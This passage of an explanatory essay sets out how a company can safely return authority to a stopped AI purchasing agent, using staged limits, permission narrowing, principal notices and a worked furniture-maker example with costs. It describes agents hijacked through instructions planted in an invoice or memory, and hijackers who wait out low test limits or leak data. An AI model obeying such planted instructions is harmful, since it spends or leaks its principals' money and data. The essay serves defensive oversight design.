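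### Giving back a little at a time

Programmers already use a simple form of staged return called a *circuit breaker*. If a program keeps getting errors from another service, the circuit breaker blocks the program's requests to that service. After a set time, it lets a few requests through as a test. If they succeed, traffic returns to normal. If they fail, the circuit breaker blocks requests for another waiting period.

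A few successful tests are weak evidence that an agent has been fixed. Suppose a fault makes a purchasing agent order the wrong item one time in 20. Ten test orders would still all be correct about 60% of the time. The agent would need to get 59 orders right in a row before the chance of missing the fault fell below 5%. A company should therefore set a minimum number of correct actions for each stage, as well as a length in days.

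Tests are even worse at catching a hijacker. A broken service fails whether or not anyone is testing it, but a hijacker can leave the agent alone while the limits are low and wait for them to rise. Low limits during the test cap what an impatient hijacker can steal. To stop a patient one, the company has to find and remove whatever let him in.

*Staged return* also needs a gate that can do more than allow or refuse an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes six other ways to intervene: pause the action, send it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action's details, defer it until some condition is met, or roll back its effects. Narrowing permissions is the most useful after a stop. A company could let the agent read stock records on the first day and buy from three known suppliers on the second.

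In Tallam's design, permissions can expire, and an agent never has more authority than anyone in the chain that delegated the task to it. Suppose a manager who may spend $5,000 gives the main agent a limit of $500. If that agent starts a helper, the helper can't spend more than $500, even if its own configuration allows $2,000. But ten helpers with $500 each could spend $5,000 between them, so during a staged return the gate has to apply one limit to their combined spending.

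Tallam checked that the central decision-making software narrows permissions correctly and measured its speed. Each decision took a few millionths of a second, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle. Tallam has not yet tested the complete system on a live agent.

### A procedure for returning authority

A company first has to decide whether it is lifting a freeze or handing the agent over. If the same person will control the agent with the same powers, the company can usually just lift the freeze quickly. But unlike a bank account, an agent can change while its owner stays the same. Its memory may still hold an attacker's instructions, which it would follow again once the freeze was lifted. So before a freeze is lifted quickly, someone should check that the agent's memory, instructions and credentials haven't changed unexpectedly, and that the alarm has an innocent explanation.

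If there is a new controller, or the agent may still be compromised, the company should take more care:

1. Confirm who is asking through a channel the agent can't reach. An agent that reads the office email could read a code sent there or write the approval itself. A call to a number registered in advance is better, and so is a meeting in person.
2. Notify every principal. The notice should name the person who will take control, the powers they will get and the time this will happen, and explain how to cancel it. The agent must not be able to delete the notice.
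3. Remove the cause and replace the credentials. If possible, restore the agent's memory from a copy made before the trouble began. Old keys should stay dead even if nobody can show that a thief copied them.
4. Wait, and let any principal cancel. The length of the wait depends on the same balance between theft and inconvenience as for an account.
5. Return read access first, then small actions, then full powers. Someone other than the person who asked for the return should check the agent's work before each increase.
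6. Stop the agent again at once if there is a new alarm. After a real one, it should go back to the first stage, because the repair has failed.

Read access can be harmful too. If an agent can read a customer list and send email, a hijacker can use the agent to steal the list. At the first stage, the agent should therefore be able to read but not send anything outside the company. The combination can still be dangerous at later stages. Tallam suggests that the gate should record what an agent has read, so that it can block outside messages for the rest of a session in which the agent has opened confidential files.

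If any principal can cancel the handover, one stubborn or dishonest principal could keep the agent stopped forever. A cancellation should stop the handover at once, but the person who cancelled should have to explain why within a day or so. If the principals still disagree, someone they chose in advance should decide.

### A mistaken stop and a suspected hijack

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent that can spend up to $5,000 a day on materials. Each eight-hour working day without the agent costs the firm $400 in staff time and late orders.

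At 10:00 on a Tuesday, a colleague in the workshop sees an order for $1,200 of oak from a supplier he has never heard of, and pauses the agent. The purchasing manager, who normally controls it, gets an alert and extends the pause at 10:08 while she checks. She finds that the firm signed a contract with the supplier the week before. Nobody has changed the agent's memory, limits or credentials, so at 10:40 she lifts the freeze with her usual login and security key. The gate is still holding three orders. She cancels one that a colleague has since placed by phone, releases the other two and finishes at 10:45.

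The mistake has cost the firm about $37.50. The manager doesn't have to wait or start with a lower limit, because she has the same powers over the same agent as she did at 9:59. Afterward, she tells the other principals what happened.

The second case begins at 9:00 on a Monday, when the bank questions a $4,800 payment from the agent to an account opened the day before. Someone also stole the purchasing manager's laptop over the weekend, so her login may not be safe. The firm decides that its operations director should take over the agent.

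| Time | What people do | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | A finance clerk stops the agent, and the firm revokes its credentials | Nothing |
| Monday 9:30 | The owner phones the purchasing manager and the agent's supplier | Nothing |
| Monday 14:00 | The operations director asks the owner, in person, for control | Nothing |
| Tuesday 12:00 | A technician finds planted instructions in an invoice, restores a clean memory and prepares new credentials. All principals get 48 hours' notice of the handover | Nothing |
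| Thursday 12:00 | Nobody has cancelled, and the owner and purchasing manager confirm that they have read the notice | Read prices and stock records, and draft orders for staff to place |
| Friday 12:00 | The finance clerk finds that the drafts match what the firm needs | Spend up to $500 a day with existing suppliers |
| Next Tuesday 12:00 | The clerk has checked every order | Spend up to $5,000 a day |

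The agent is completely idle for a little over three working days, which costs $1,350. Suppose that on the first day after that, its drafts save the firm only half of the usual $400, and that each of the two days with a $500 limit costs $150. The total is $1,850, nearly 50 times the cost of the mistaken stop.

The stage with the $500 limit is worthwhile only if there is a real chance that the technician missed something. Suppose a thief still controls the agent and spends up to the limit each day, and the firm notices after two days. He would take $10,000 at the full limit but only $1,000 at the lower one, so the lower limit would save $9,000. It costs $300, so it pays for itself if the chance that the agent is still hijacked is above about 3%. If the technician is nearly certain that the agent is clean, the firm could skip this stage. A thief could defeat it by waiting until Tuesday, so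 the firm should keep requiring a person's approval for any payment to a new account.

### When a slow return does more harm than good

If every stop led to the longer procedure, the colleague's mistake about the oak would also have cost $1,850, and he would have had good reason to keep quiet. Suppose stopping a hijacked agent would save $10,000. Under the freezing rule, he should press the button when the chance of a hijack is above about 0.4% if a mistake costs $37.50, or above about 16% if it costs $1,850. If he thought the chance was 5%, he would stop the agent in the first case but not in the second. The company therefore shouldn't send mistakes through the longer procedure just in case.

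Long stops are expensive even when the danger is real, but the company can often keep part of the work going. The US bill would have the Secretary consider measures such as moving work that depends on a stopped system to a backup or an earlier version. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It paused internal uses that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but kept developing it. In Tesla's 2023 recall of about two million cars, Perez notes, the company added warnings and restrictions to its Autosteer feature through a software update, and every car stayed on the road. A partial stop works only if the remaining activity is safe, so it wouldn't have been enough for the 737 MAX.

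Some requests can't wait. If the furniture maker needs glue by noon to finish a large order, the operations director will want to skip the 48-hour wait. But once people can skip it, they may do so whenever waiting is inconvenient. Suppose a company changes the controllers of its agents 20 times a year, and managers use the emergency route for 16 of those changes. A thief could then get through by posing as a manager in a hurry, because such requests would be routine.

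An emergency route is safer if it gives people less authority than they would get by waiting. It might let two employees together approve one order of up to $1,000. The permission would expire after an hour, and every principal would be notified. The director could then buy her glue, but a thief who deceived both employees would get only one order, not control of the agent. The early return of Mythos to selected organizations was similar, since it met an urgent need without reopening the model to everyone. If staff still use the emergency route every week, the ordinary one is probably too slow and the company should shorten it.

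A wait can also pass without anyone checking. In the experiment on login alerts, only 22% of the people who should have changed their password did so within two days. If each of an agent's three principals independently had the same 22% chance of reacting to a false handover, the chance that at least one would react would be just over half. The actual chance may be lower, because each principal may assume that another is dealing with it.

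When a Victorian train stopped on the line, its guard walked back and placed small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next train. A driver who set one off had to stop and then go forward cautiously. Perez quotes a sensible rule from the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, under which a driver who saw no signal after the explosion had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

A bank can't apply that rule to millions of customers, because many of them never read their messages. But a company knows who its agent's principals are and can phone them, so it can keep the agent stopped until at least two of them (or one, if there is only one) have confirmed that they read the notice and looked at the evidence. Some researchers would go further and build processors that stop running AI models unless someone regularly renews their permission. That safeguard depends on whoever renews the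 permission actually checking.

Government orders are harder, because the official who fails to respond doesn't suffer from the delay. Under the US bill, if officials don't answer a company's petition, its system stays off. Perez's proposed expiry date would prevent this, but it could also end a justified stop because officials were slow to renew it, as with frozen bank accounts. That risk seems acceptable for most orders, but if a system could cause mass deaths, a court should have to approve the return of its authority even if the agency has missed its deadline.
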